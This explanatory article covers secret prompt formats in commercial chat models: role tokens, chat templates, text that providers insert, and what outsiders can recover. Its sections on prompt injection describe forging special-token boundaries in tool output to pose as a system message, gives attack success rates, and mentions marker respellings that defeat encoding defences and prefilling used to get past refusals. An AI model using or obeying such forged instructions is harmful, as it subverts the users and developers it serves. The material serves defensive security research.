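# Hidden prompt formats in commercial language models, and what their secrecy means for defence and auditing

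## How does a chat model know who said what?

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that predict how a given text continues. The model receives a conversation as a single sequence of text rather than as separate messages. Before each reply, software builds this sequence by joining the provider's standing instructions, the instructions of the developer who built the application, the user's messages, the model's earlier answers and any documents or search results. It also adds markers that show where each piece came from. The markers and the rule for joining the pieces make up the model's prompt format.

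The prompt format of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, normally comes with the download. Companies that sell closed models, which customers can reach only through the company's own product or programming interface, often keep part or all of the format secret. The format's markers matter for security because they separate the user's instructions from text the user only asked the model to summarise, such as a web page. Secrecy might therefore deny attackers useful information, but it also prevents researchers, customers and auditors from seeing exactly what a model received.

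### From messages to one sequence

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model works only with these numbers. *MetaBreak* (2025), a study of attacks on online chat services, explains that chat models usually also have special tokens, which are extra vocabulary entries that stand for structure rather than ordinary text. A special token that marks where a message begins or ends, or who is speaking, is a role token. The role is the label of origin: system, developer, user, assistant (the model) or tool (a program the model can call, such as a web search).

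Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used library for open-weight models, explains that a chat model still works by continuing a sequence. Its makers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then train it further on conversations in which markers separate the messages. A developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role and content, and the chat template turns the list into one sequence of tokens. Many templates also append the opening of an assistant message. Without it, the model may, for example, continue the user's message instead of answering it.

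Formats vary between models, even those built on the same base. Hugging Face's guide shows two models built on Mistral-7B. One puts a marker before and after each user message, and the other puts a marker with the speaker's role before every message. Google's Gemma 2 template has no system role, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) ran its Gemma conversations without the system prompt it gave to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

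Wrong markers make a model less accurate. In *Separator Injection Attack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four open-weight models classification and multiple-choice questions with the user and assistant markers in their proper places, swapped, doubled or missing. Accuracy was highest with the standard arrangement. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 scored 24.5 percentage points lower with its worst arrangement than with its best. The models had seven or eight billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may handle wrong markers better.

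In principle, a chat model can tell who said what by finding the most recent special token and reading the role name that follows it, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. A transformer, the standard architecture of language models, can do this with two layers. But training does not guarantee that a model learns this method. In ordinary conversations, short requests come from users and blocks of structured data come from tools, so a model that infers the role from style would do almost as well. Experiments by Edelman and colleagues, and by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, indicate that current models rely on stylistic cues a good deal.

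### "What is 2 + 2?" in the harmony format

OpenAI publishes the format of gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, under the name harmony. OpenAI's developer guide has enough detail to follow one question all the way through. It lists seven special tokens:

| Token | ID | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| start | 200006 | the beginning of a message; the role comes next |
| message | 200008 | the end of the header and the beginning of the content |
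| end | 200007 | the end of a message |
| channel | 200005 | the name of the channel, inside the header |
| constrain | 200003 | the data type of a tool call |
| call | 200012 | the model wants to call a tool and stops |
| return | 200002 | the model has finished its answer and stops |

The renderer serialises the question as token 200006, the word "user", token 200008, "What is 2 + 2?" in ordinary tokens, and token 200007. It then writes token 200006 again and the word "assistant" (ID 173781), and the model continues from there.

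The guide's sample answer is 36 tokens long. It begins with token 200005 and the word "analysis" (35644), followed by 200008 and eighteen ordinary tokens of reasoning that restates the question and describes the arithmetic as simple. Token 200007 closes this message. A new one opens with 200006, "assistant", 200005, "final" (17196) and 200008. Eight tokens then spell out "2 + 2 = 4.", and 200002 ends the answer. Only seven of the 36 tokens are special. The word "assistant" is an ordinary vocabulary entry that counts as a role name because it follows the start token, 200006.

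Harmony sorts the model's output by purpose into three channels, named "analysis", "final" and "commentary". The analysis channel holds the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI advises developers not to show this to users, because the company did not train it to the same safety standards as the final output. The final channel holds what the user should see. The commentary channel carries most calls to the developer's own functions, and sometimes a short message saying what the model is about to do.

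Harmony has all five roles. The system message gives the model's identity and knowledge cutoff, the current date, how much the model should reason and any built-in tools. The developer message contains the application's instructions and its list of functions, so it is what most people mean by a system prompt. User, assistant and tool messages contain the rest of the conversation.

A tool result enters the sequence as another message. In the guide's example, the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes an assistant message on the commentary channel, addressed in the header to a weather function and containing the city, and ends it with token 200012. The application runs the function and builds a reply: token 200006, the function's name in place of a role, the assistant as recipient, the channel name, token 200008, the result (sunny, 20 degrees) and token 200007. It then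 adds 200006 and "assistant", and the model resumes. The weather service's text is now in the same sequence as the user's, and only the header distinguishes them. If the tool had fetched a web page, whoever wrote the page would have written that part of the model's input.

The sequence also changes between turns. When the user asks a follow-up question, the application should delete the earlier chain of thought and replace the stored answer's final token, 200002, with 200007. If the model is in the middle of calling tools, the application should keep the chain of thought. Someone who has the visible conversation but not these rules cannot reconstruct what the model received.

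### Ranks, and attacks on them

Roles also carry authority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper from OpenAI, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) likened the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, whoever wrote it. They proposed training models to favour text in a higher role when it conflicts with text in a lower one. They ranked the system message highest, followed by the user's message, the model's own output and tool output.

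Under this rule, a model should still follow lower-ranking instructions that are compatible with higher-ranking ones. If a developer sets up a car-sales assistant and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should comply because the request fits the developer's purpose. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to clashing instructions as if it had never seen the lower-ranking ones. They report that defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and that resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30% although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

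The meaning of "system" has changed since 2024, when the system message belonged to the application developer. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system above developer, developer above user and user above tool, and the harmony format places the assistant between user and tool. The top ranks now belong to the provider. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's explanation of its rulebook for model behaviour, puts hard rules at "root" or "system" level, where neither developers nor users can override them.

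Providers deliberately teach models this ranking, and ordinary training data reinforces it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) observes that in training conversations, the assistant usually obeys the text in high-ranking roles. A privileged label therefore increases the influence of the text inside it, which gives attackers a reason to forge one.

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model obeys text from a low-trust source as if it came from a trusted one. In a direct injection, the user of an application types the text. In an indirect injection, a third party plants it in a web page, email or document that the model will later process. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks target trained refusals rather than a rule in the system prompt, so they don't override anyone's instructions. Jailbreaks and injections can still overlap.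 Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a system prompt or a past reply of the assistant.

Studies usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which it achieves its stated goal, but they define that goal differently. InjecAgent, a benchmark for models that use tools, counts a success when the model calls the tool that the attacker named. AgentDojo, another benchmark, lets the tools run and checks whether the attacker's task is complete. Interpreting the rate also requires a baseline. On one family of AgentDojo tasks, Edelman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of malicious tasks that arrived inside tool output disguised as a user message, and 49.8% when the user asked directly. The disguise therefore worked nearly as well as being the user, although the first figure alone would suggest that the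 model resisted about half the time. Their test was permissive because nothing filtered or escaped characters in the tool output.

### One token or six

In the harmony example, every special token came from the renderer. Whether that is true of a running service depends on how its software encodes text from users and tools. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) gives an example from Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini, where the marker that opens the assistant's turn has the reserved ID 32001. When Willison passed the marker's characters to the Hugging Face tokenizer in its default setting, he got that one ID. With an option available since August 2023, the same characters became six ordinary tokens: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958.

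A web page could contain the text of the marker that ends a message, followed by the text of the marker that opens a system message. If the server encodes this text as reserved IDs, the model receives the same sequence that the template would have produced for a real boundary. If the server encodes it as ordinary tokens, the model receives text that resembles a boundary but lacks the reserved IDs that mark a real one.

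Some software guards against the mix-up. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error by default if its input contains the text of a special token. A comment in the copy hosted by GeneNetwork explains that such tokens can be used to trick a model. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, encodes text and special tokens with separate functions in its renderer for the Inkling format. Li and colleagues note that some models use readable words such as "USER" as markers. Those models lack this protection because their markers have no reserved ID to withhold.

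Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much the reserved ID helps an attacker. They put a forged block in a tool result. The block closed the tool's message, opened a system message with the attacker's instruction and then reopened the user's turn. One version encoded the markers as reserved IDs and another encoded them as ordinary tokens. The ordinary-token version is longer, so a control kept the reserved IDs and split ordinary words elsewhere into more tokens until the lengths matched. Across 400 InjecAgent cases for each of two attack types, ordinary encoding lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS. On Llama 3.1, the success rate of one attack type fell from 98% to 40%, below the 52% for the same instruction with role labels in plain words.

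For Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the gap was 8 points for one attack type and close to zero for the other, because the model still recognised the forged turn from its wording. When the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning step, the 8-point gap widened to 50. They attribute the gap to chat training, in which the reserved token appears only at real message boundaries, so its learned vector (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model) comes to signal that a new instruction has begun. Without that vector, the model has to infer the boundary from the text, which Qwen3-8B often managed by reasoning.

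Ordinary encoding is thus a real defence, but the large reductions in attack success were against a fixed attack. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, does better. When Zhan and colleagues searched for alternative spellings of the markers, the best one achieved a success rate within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the rate without the defence. The Hugging Face option is also incomplete because it covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special, and many configurations leave out the markers that surround tool calls and tool results. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, 255 had this gap.

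A role token and a harmless imitation of it decode to identical text, so a log that stores characters shows the same string for both, and only the token IDs differ. Zhan and colleagues could compare the IDs because they ran open-weight models on their own servers. An interface that accepts only strings does not allow this comparison.

Willison was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the encoding mistake to SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a badly written site executes them. The comparison fits the encoding mistake well, but it fits prompt injection as a whole much less well, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Databases have a complete remedy, the parameterised query, which prevents the database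 from treating a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it uses every token, whatever its label, to predict the next one. Correct encoding stops a web page from producing a genuine role token, but a persuasive sentence on the page can still influence the model even when it is correctly labelled as tool output.

### Four layers

Role tokens and the chat template are two of the four layers between a request and an answer. It helps to consider each layer separately because a provider can publish one and withhold another. Role tokens are vocabulary entries, each with an ID and a learned vector. The chat template determines where they go, along with details such as how to label a tool result and when to drop old reasoning.

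Provider-inserted text is text that the provider adds to a caller's request, such as the company's own system prompt, instructions for tools, or reminders in the middle of a conversation. Serving software can also add text, even something as small as a date. For example, vLLM writes the current date into the system message of gpt-oss if the caller doesn't supply one, so the same request produces different sequences on different days. According to a warning in the code, this makes the program non-deterministic.

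Filters outside the model add nothing to the sequence. Some use a separate classifier to screen requests or answers, while others remove the characters of special tokens from the input before it reaches the model. Probes, small classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity, can be grouped with filters because they also add no text. Edelman and colleagues report that Anthropic uses probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

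The term "prompt format" covers the role tokens and the chat template, but not filters or text the provider inserts, such as its system prompt. A leak of that system prompt may therefore reveal nothing about the tokens that surrounded it.

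## What do commercial providers publish about their prompt formats, and why do they hide the rest?

Companies that sell closed models publish more of the wording they add to conversations than of the tokens and templates that format it. Anthropic and xAI post system prompts for their chatbots. OpenAI has published the whole format of gpt-oss, but it withholds the role tokens and chat template of the GPT models it sells. It was more open in March 2023, when it described the format behind ChatGPT in a public file and explained some of the design choices.

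### ChatML

When OpenAI first let developers build on the ChatGPT model, it asked them to send a list of messages, each with a role and content. The launch announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, mentioned in an aside that OpenAI's software still turned this list into tokens, using a new format called Chat Markup Language (ChatML).

OpenAI described ChatML in a file in its Python code repository. It later removed the file, but *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023) preserves a copy. In ChatML, one special token opens a message and another closes it. The role name follows the opening token as ordinary text, much as in harmony. OpenAI called the file a preview and said developers did not need to handle the format themselves, but could "expect to have the option in the future".

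The file shows the same conversation written in two ways. The first is a list in which every special token is a separate, labelled item, so anything a user types remains ordinary text. The second is a single long string with the special tokens spelled out in characters. OpenAI called this the "unsafe raw string" format and warned that it "inherently allows injections from user input containing special-token syntax". It compared the problem to SQL injection, as Karpathy and Willison later did in 2024.

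ChatML's labels show the model where each piece of text came from, which OpenAI wrote offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". But labels help only if the model has learned to use them, and OpenAI conceded in the same file that it had trained its models on only a few system messages. Examples in the user's messages influenced the models much more, so OpenAI suggested moving instructions there if the system message didn't work. In Edelman and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4, disguised tool output worked nearly as well as a direct request, which suggests that injections were still unsolved in 2026.

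For a time, developers could use the raw format through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which sells OpenAI's models. *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, from Microsoft, shows how to send GPT-3.5 Turbo a single string with the markers typed out. It also gives the markers' token IDs, which are 100264 for the start of a message and 100265 for the end. In its example, a user message containing only "Hello", followed by the opening of the assistant's reply, takes seven tokens, three of them special.

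Developers with raw access had to secure their applications themselves. Microsoft recommended that they block special tokens in user input and check that every prompt was well formed. Yet the sample function on the same page inserts each message's text between the markers without any such check. A developer who copied it without adding checks would probably have created the vulnerability that OpenAI had warned about.

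The access was also limited to the first version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March 2023, which Microsoft retired for standard deployment in February 2025. Developers could reach GPT-4 only by sending structured messages.

After OpenAI removed the ChatML file from version 1.0 of its Python library, a developer, hanchung.lee, asked on the company's forum when an updated version would appear. Logan Kilpatrick, who co-wrote the 2023 launch announcement, replied that he did not expect OpenAI to publish it again, although that might change. He gave no reason, and he did not address another participant's claim that OpenAI had already switched to different, undocumented tokens with its June 2023 models.

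In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its rulebook for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2024), with one example of how a message "might appear" as tokens. The assistant in the example sends a line of code to Python, and special tokens mark the start of the message, the recipient, the content and the end of the turn. OpenAI declined to discuss the token format further because the document dealt with whole messages. If the example was accurate, the format had changed since ChatML, and it also differs from harmony, which has tokens for the channel and for tool calls but none for the recipient.

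ChatML remained in use outside OpenAI. PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate*, a documentation page for a fine-tuning library, describes it as the default chat template for Hugging Face models.

### Published system prompts

Anthropic keeps a public archive of the system prompts for its Claude chatbot. The archive goes back to Claude 3 in July 2024, according to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, reports in its comparison of AI companies, *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), that Anthropic has also committed to logging changes to the prompts. By November 2025 the institute had counted four updates to the Claude Sonnet 3.5 prompt and one to the Claude Opus 4 prompt.

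The prompts contain facts about the service that users would otherwise have trouble finding. One Anthropic prompt includes an explanation Claude can give users who select a Claude Fable model but receive an answer from Claude Opus 5 because a safeguard has rerouted their query. Readers could not learn from the role tokens alone that a different model may answer.

The archive still doesn't let a reader reconstruct everything that Claude receives in a chat with web search. In *System prompts*, Anthropic says that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The published prompts have also left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, so Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, had to use leaked text for those.

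The published prompts also do not apply to Anthropic's programming interface. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the chatbot's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the interface without a system prompt, in both single requests and longer conversations.

xAI began publishing its prompts after a failure. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated replies on the social network X. The company blamed an unauthorised change, posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised to keep doing so, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. Igor Babuschkin of xAI gave a reason for openness in a post that has since disappeared: "users should be able to see" what the company asks Grok to do.

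Two months after the promise, Grok produced antisemitic posts. xAI blamed instructions in a system prompt, including a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison points out in his archive *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that this line was missing from the history of the published prompts. He called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. xAI did publish its later corrections, including an instruction to reason independently of the stated beliefs of Elon Musk and the company.

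xAI publishes Grok's system prompts in a public repository, which was still available on its GitHub page in late 2026. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited the company with regularly releasing the full text of the system prompt across its Grok products. Willison's April 2026 statement that Anthropic is the only major laboratory that publishes the system prompts of its chat products therefore goes too far. But publication does not prove that the text matches what Grok receives, and in July 2025 the two differed.

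Several companies also publish prompts for coding agents, programs that write and run code on the customer's computer. Mistral released its agent, Vibe, under an open-source licence in December 2025, with the main prompts in separate files. The instructions that OpenAI's Codex gives GPT-5.5 are readable too. According to Willison, they tell the model not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless the user's query clearly calls for it. Codex also adds prompts automatically at the end of a turn when the user has set it a goal.

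xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, has a prompt for its subagents that forbids them to reveal its contents, although anyone can read it in the source code, as Willison noticed. Hiding such text would achieve little in any case. The program sends it from the user's machine, where the user can intercept it. Willison did this with Claude Code, Anthropic's closed-source coding agent.

### Text added to developers' requests

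When a developer sends Claude a request that includes tools, the model receives more than the developer's system prompt. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes how the programming interface builds a special system prompt around the developer's own.

Anthropic's description shows that the prompt starts with a sentence telling the model that it has tools, followed by formatting instructions, a note on how to write parameters, the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt and the tool settings. Anthropic publishes much of the wording but replaces the formatting instructions with a placeholder. A developer can therefore see that Anthropic's text comes before their own, but can't see the exact instructions for writing a tool call. Anthropic's pricing documentation also lists how many tokens the added prompt uses for each model, since customers pay for them.

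Developers discovered a similar addition to GPT-5 by testing it. In August 2025, Willison asked the model for the current date through OpenAI's interface without supplying it, and GPT-5 answered correctly (*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, 2025). He then added a system prompt asking for French, and GPT-5 gave the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the source of the date. Because a model's parameters do not contain a clock, added text is the natural explanation.

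OpenAI has since confirmed that GPT-5.5 already has the current date, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and therefore advises developers to leave it out of their prompts.

The evidence for the rest of the text is weaker. Tommy Hughes, another user, got GPT-5 to produce a longer passage. It described the model as an assistant accessed through an API, set a default verbosity of 3 on a scale of 1 to 10, and listed the channels "analysis", "commentary" and "final". Willison could not confirm the wording but thought it was probably accurate. Similar text had leaked from ChatGPT before, and when he asked GPT-5 for its verbosity setting, it gave a figure of about 3 out of 10.

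In the forum thread *TO OPENAI*, a developer reported a passage with the same description of the model, plus a knowledge cutoff and advice to avoid heavy formatting. A participant in another thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, posted a longer version for GPT-5.2, with rules about tone, flattery and emojis. Several people obtained similar text, so the model is less likely to have invented all of it, but OpenAI has not confirmed the wording.

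Developers had practical objections. According to the complaint in *TO OPENAI*, the inserted date is wrong for some customers in other time zones, and the formatting advice competes with the developer's own instructions and outranks them. The old knowledge cutoff could also lead the model to reject newer information that the application had retrieved. Another post in the thread raised cost as a concern, since providers can reuse stored computation when a prompt's beginning stays the same, and a new date at midnight UTC would break the match for everyone.

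These were user reports rather than controlled measurements, but one developer ran a small test in February 2026. To fix the date for an evaluation, they told four models to behave as though it were 6 February. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* reports that GPT-5.2 accepted the instruction, while GPT-5 mini gave the date as 12 February. The effect of the inserted text therefore varies between models, so developers have to test for it.

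The *TO OPENAI* complaint asked OpenAI to remove the hidden text or provide a switch to disable it. Willison asked for documentation instead, writing that he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what it contained.

### The start of the answer and the reasoning behind it

Part of the format concerns who may write in the assistant's role. In a technique called prefilling, a developer writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from them. Anthropic once promoted this technique. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called prefilling a "unique ability" and recommended it for skipping introductions, enforcing a data format or keeping Claude in character.

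Newer Claude models no longer accept prefilled answers. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1, requests that include one return an error, as they did with Claude Fable 5, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead. OpenAI set a related limit in 2023, when it did not let callers have the model complete a partial message in ChatML.

Anthropic can prefill the assistant message even where customers cannot. It explains that its interface does this when a developer requires Claude to call a tool, so the model makes the call without any introduction. On Claude Fable 5.1, forcing a tool call also returns an error.

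Providers also restrict access to the model's reasoning. Anyone who runs gpt-oss gets its raw chain of thought in the analysis channel. For OpenAI's closed models, the interface returns summarised reasoning, which Willison says his software can display (*480 posts tagged “openai”*). When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, users could neither see its reasoning tokens nor turn the reasoning off, according to Willison.

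Claude Opus 5 returns an empty reasoning field unless the developer asks for a summary. During tool use, the developer must still send every block of reasoning back unchanged, even if the readable field is empty. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for the model, the API rejects blocks that the developer has edited, reordered or partly dropped. Developers therefore have to resend part of the conversation that they cannot fully read.

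### The inventory in late 2026

The table shows what each company has published or refused to publish about its products' prompt formats, with gpt-oss for comparison. A dash means that none of the sources in the table contains evidence of either.

| Product | Role tokens | Template | Provider-inserted text | Raw reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT | Withheld, according to hanchung.lee's exchange with Kilpatrick | Withheld apart from one example by OpenAI | Partly published: date by OpenAI, Codex prompts according to Willison | Withheld; summaries available, according to Willison |
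| OpenAI: gpt-oss | Published by OpenAI | Published by OpenAI | Published as a recommended system message by OpenAI | Published by OpenAI |
| Anthropic: Claude | – | Partly published, for tools, by Anthropic | Partly published by Anthropic | Withheld; summaries on request from Anthropic |
| Google: Gemini | – | – | Withheld, according to the Future of Life Institute | – |
| xAI: Grok | – | – | Partly published, according to Willison | Withheld for Grok 4, according to Willison |
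| Meta: Llama | – | – | Withheld, according to the Future of Life Institute | – |
| Mistral | – | – | Partly published, for Vibe, according to Willison | – |

The entries for Google and Meta date from November 2025, and either company may have changed its practice since. The entries are also about system prompts, which reveal little about the format. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 with their role tokens and templates, but these don't show which tokens Google uses in Gemini or what text Meta adds in its own products.

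OpenAI's two families have more visible similarities. OpenAI designed harmony to resemble the Responses API, the interface through which developers use its closed models. The passage Hughes extracted from GPT-5 also has a line about valid channels that matches harmony's system message word for word. But harmony's message sets the reasoning effort to "high", while the GPT-5 passage has a number labelled "Juice" in its place. An outsider can use harmony as a first guess at the GPT-5 format, but cannot assume that the IDs and the rest of the template are identical.

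### Reasons, stated and inferred

The clearest security reason a provider has given is in OpenAI's ChatML file, which warns that raw strings let users inject special tokens. This is a reason to make callers send structured messages, so that the provider's software can encode their text safely, but not to keep the format secret. A service can encode user text correctly even if users know what the markers look like, and OpenAI's file printed the special tokens on the same page as the warning.

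OpenAI has also cited convenience. In 2023 it told developers that they could use its higher-level interface instead of dealing with ChatML directly. It tells people who use gpt-oss through another company's service that they need not worry about the harmony format, because the service handles it. Most developers probably prefer this, but convenience does not explain why a provider would leave the format undocumented for those who want to read about it.

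One reason for secrecy, partly stated and partly inferred, is the freedom to change the format. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was still developing ChatML and planned to add other metadata to the headers. Microsoft also told its customers to expect changes. Any change to the tokens could have broken applications that built their own ChatML strings, whereas a provider that accepts structured messages can revise its template behind the interface. OpenAI did not say that it removed the file for this reason. But the preserved copy opens with a notice that the company no longer maintained the page, and OpenAI may have considered an outdated description worse than none.

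Outsiders have suggested competition as a motive. On the day of the launch, Rickard argued in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* that a text-in, text-out service is easy to replace, sometimes by changing a single line of code. He thought formats such as ChatML would tie customers to OpenAI. His argument concerns structured formats in general, and it applied to ChatML while the format was public. Secrecy might strengthen the effect by making a compatible copy harder to build. Yet ChatML's later use in open models suggests that publishing a format can also help competitors, which gives a company some reason to stop publishing.

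OpenAI warns in its gpt-oss guide that the raw chain of thought might contain harmful content. That is a safety reason to hide it from the public, but OpenAI lets developers who run gpt-oss read all of it, so the warning cannot fully explain why developers who use the closed models get only summaries. A better explanation would be that OpenAI wants to stop competitors from using the detailed reasoning to train their own models, but this is an inference.

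Anthropic may have ended prefilling for a related safety reason, though this too is an inference. A developer who can write the opening of an answer can start it with words of agreement, which could help get past a refusal.

According to OpenAI's 2024 rulebook, a model should normally respect a developer's request to keep a system prompt private, because the developer might regard the prompt as intellectual property or find its exact contents embarrassing. The rulebook places OpenAI's own messages in a separate "platform" role. The intellectual property argument would also apply to a provider's own prompts, but OpenAI made it only on behalf of developers.

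In their documents and replies, the providers give no reason for some of the gaps. Kilpatrick did not explain why OpenAI would leave ChatML unpublished, and Anthropic does not explain the placeholder in its description of the tool prompt. In the *TO OPENAI* thread, the developers who objected to GPT-5's inserted text also received no explanation.

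## How much of a hidden format can outsiders recover?

Outsiders have recovered long passages of the text that providers add to conversations, and they can often measure how many tokens a template uses. They have learned much less about the role tokens.

### Token counts

Providers charge by the token, so customers can see how many tokens each request used. OpenAI publishes the tokenizers of many of its models in the tiktoken library, so developers can count the tokens in their own text. Subtracting that count from the billed total gives the number of tokens the template added.

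OpenAI's developer guide *How to count tokens with tiktoken* contains a function that predicts a request's token count for several GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o models. For each message, the function adds three tokens plus one for the role name. It then adds three tokens per request for the opening of the assistant's reply. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* has an older function with different constants, written for a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows both functions' totals for a request with two messages, one of 10 tokens and one of 20.

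| | Tiktoken guide | Older function |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 30 | 30 |
| Fixed cost of two messages | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Two role names | 2 | 2 |
| Opening of the reply | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 42 |

With the guide's constants, the total comes to 41 tokens, of which 11 are overhead. That total alone doesn't show how the 11 tokens divide. They could be four per message and three for the opening, or five per message and one for the opening. Adding a third message shows which split is right. If it contains 5 tokens and the total rises to 50, each message adds four tokens beyond its content, which leaves three for the opening. No number of further requests would show which tokens these are or what order they come in.

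OpenAI compared the token counts from the guide's function with those from its own interface. For a sample of six messages, both gave 129 tokens on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and 124 on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The constants in this calculation are the same for all four models, so the difference comes from the newer tokenizer. The counts also matched for a request with a weather tool, at 105 tokens on the older two models and 101 on the newer two. But one of the constants for tools subtracts three tokens for a list of permitted values, so the constants may give the correct total without matching the individual parts of the template. OpenAI calls the function's results an estimate and warns that the method may change from model to model.

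The comments in the code reveal more about the format than the totals do. A comment in the guide shows that a reply opens with a start marker, the word "assistant" and a message marker. The comment in the older function shows ChatML's start and end markers, with line breaks between the parts. Developers could not have deduced either layout from a bill, and they know both because OpenAI wrote them down.

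Newer models are harder to analyse this way. The tiktoken guide matches tokenizers to models only up to GPT-4o. OpenAI's current guide to token counting, whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, describes how to get an exact count of a request's input tokens, including those for roles and message boundaries. According to the guide, GPT-5 and some other models also generate formatting tokens in their output that customers pay for but never see. The reported output total can therefore exceed the number of visible tokens even when the model has used no reasoning tokens, and OpenAI advises developers not to assume a fixed difference. In the harmony example, the user would see only eight of the answer's 36 tokens, and the total would not show how many of the rest were special.

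A token count can also suggest that the provider has inserted text. If the count for a short request were several hundred tokens higher than the request's own length, the most likely explanation would be a hidden prompt. A small difference is weaker evidence that there is no hidden prompt, because a provider could leave its own text out of the count.

### Reserved strings and open-weight relatives

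In July 2023, GPT-4 was helping the security researcher Nicholas Carlini with a question about GPT-2's tokenizer when it suddenly started discussing obesity. In *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, Carlini (2023) traced this to the end-of-text token, which marks the end of a document. The model behaved as though the token were not there when he typed it, but when the model produced the token in its own answer, it abandoned the conversation and started an unrelated text.

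Carlini guessed that the base model had learned to treat the token as the end of a document, while chat training had introduced a different token for the end of a reply. If OpenAI's software stopped only at the second token, the model would continue past the first and write the start of a new document. Carlini reported the behaviour to OpenAI on 18 July, and the company told him it was not worried about anyone exploiting it.

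The observation is good evidence that GPT-4 still used a marker from GPT-2, and that the service handled a typed copy of the marker differently from one the model generated. A filter that removed the characters from user input would explain this. The evidence about the chat format is weaker. If Carlini's guess is right, GPT-4 ended its replies with a different token, which his experiment did not identify.

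For GPT-5, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss provides a better starting point. The line about channels in the passage Hughes extracted pointed to harmony, the gpt-oss format, and OpenAI has since confirmed that GPT-5 models generate tokens to separate channels and tool calls, as gpt-oss does. The older constants in the tiktoken guide also fit harmony, which uses three markers and a one-token role name for each message. But any format with that structure would produce the same count, so the match doesn't help identify the token IDs. An attack that succeeds when it uses a related model's markers is another hint about the format, though it may have succeeded for other reasons.

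### The WhatsApp leak

Accidents sometimes expose the exact wording of hidden instructions. In October 2026, the privacy company Redact found instructions for WhatsApp's support chatbot in the code of WhatsApp's public help pages. Ordinary visitors could not see the text, according to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), which relays a report by the magazine Wired. The news agency РБК-Украина reports that Dan Saltman, Redact's founder, archived 545 help pages and found 102 hidden blocks on about 80 of them.

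On the account deletion page, a section headed "What not to say" instructed the chatbot not to recommend contacting a data protection authority. Another block barred it from citing privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, even if the user mentioned them first. If a user said they were deaf, the chatbot was to treat this as background information, not the support request. Saltman noted that many of the other instructions were simple and directed users to official support channels.

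Meta, which owns WhatsApp, removed the text after Wired asked about it. Its spokesman Joshua Breckman blamed a technical error and confirmed that the company had written the instructions for the chatbot. He said Meta wanted its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. Journalists also found the text in copies of the pages from 9 October. Breckman did not say how long it had been exposed, or whether other companies' chatbots had read it.

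Archived copies and the company's confirmation leave little doubt about the wording. It is less clear how the text reached the model. The blocks appeared under a label that included "LLMInclude", which suggests that software copied them into the chatbot's input along with the help page. The label does not show whether the blocks arrived in a system message, a developer message or a tool result, which would affect how much authority the model gave them.

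### Getting a model to repeat its instructions

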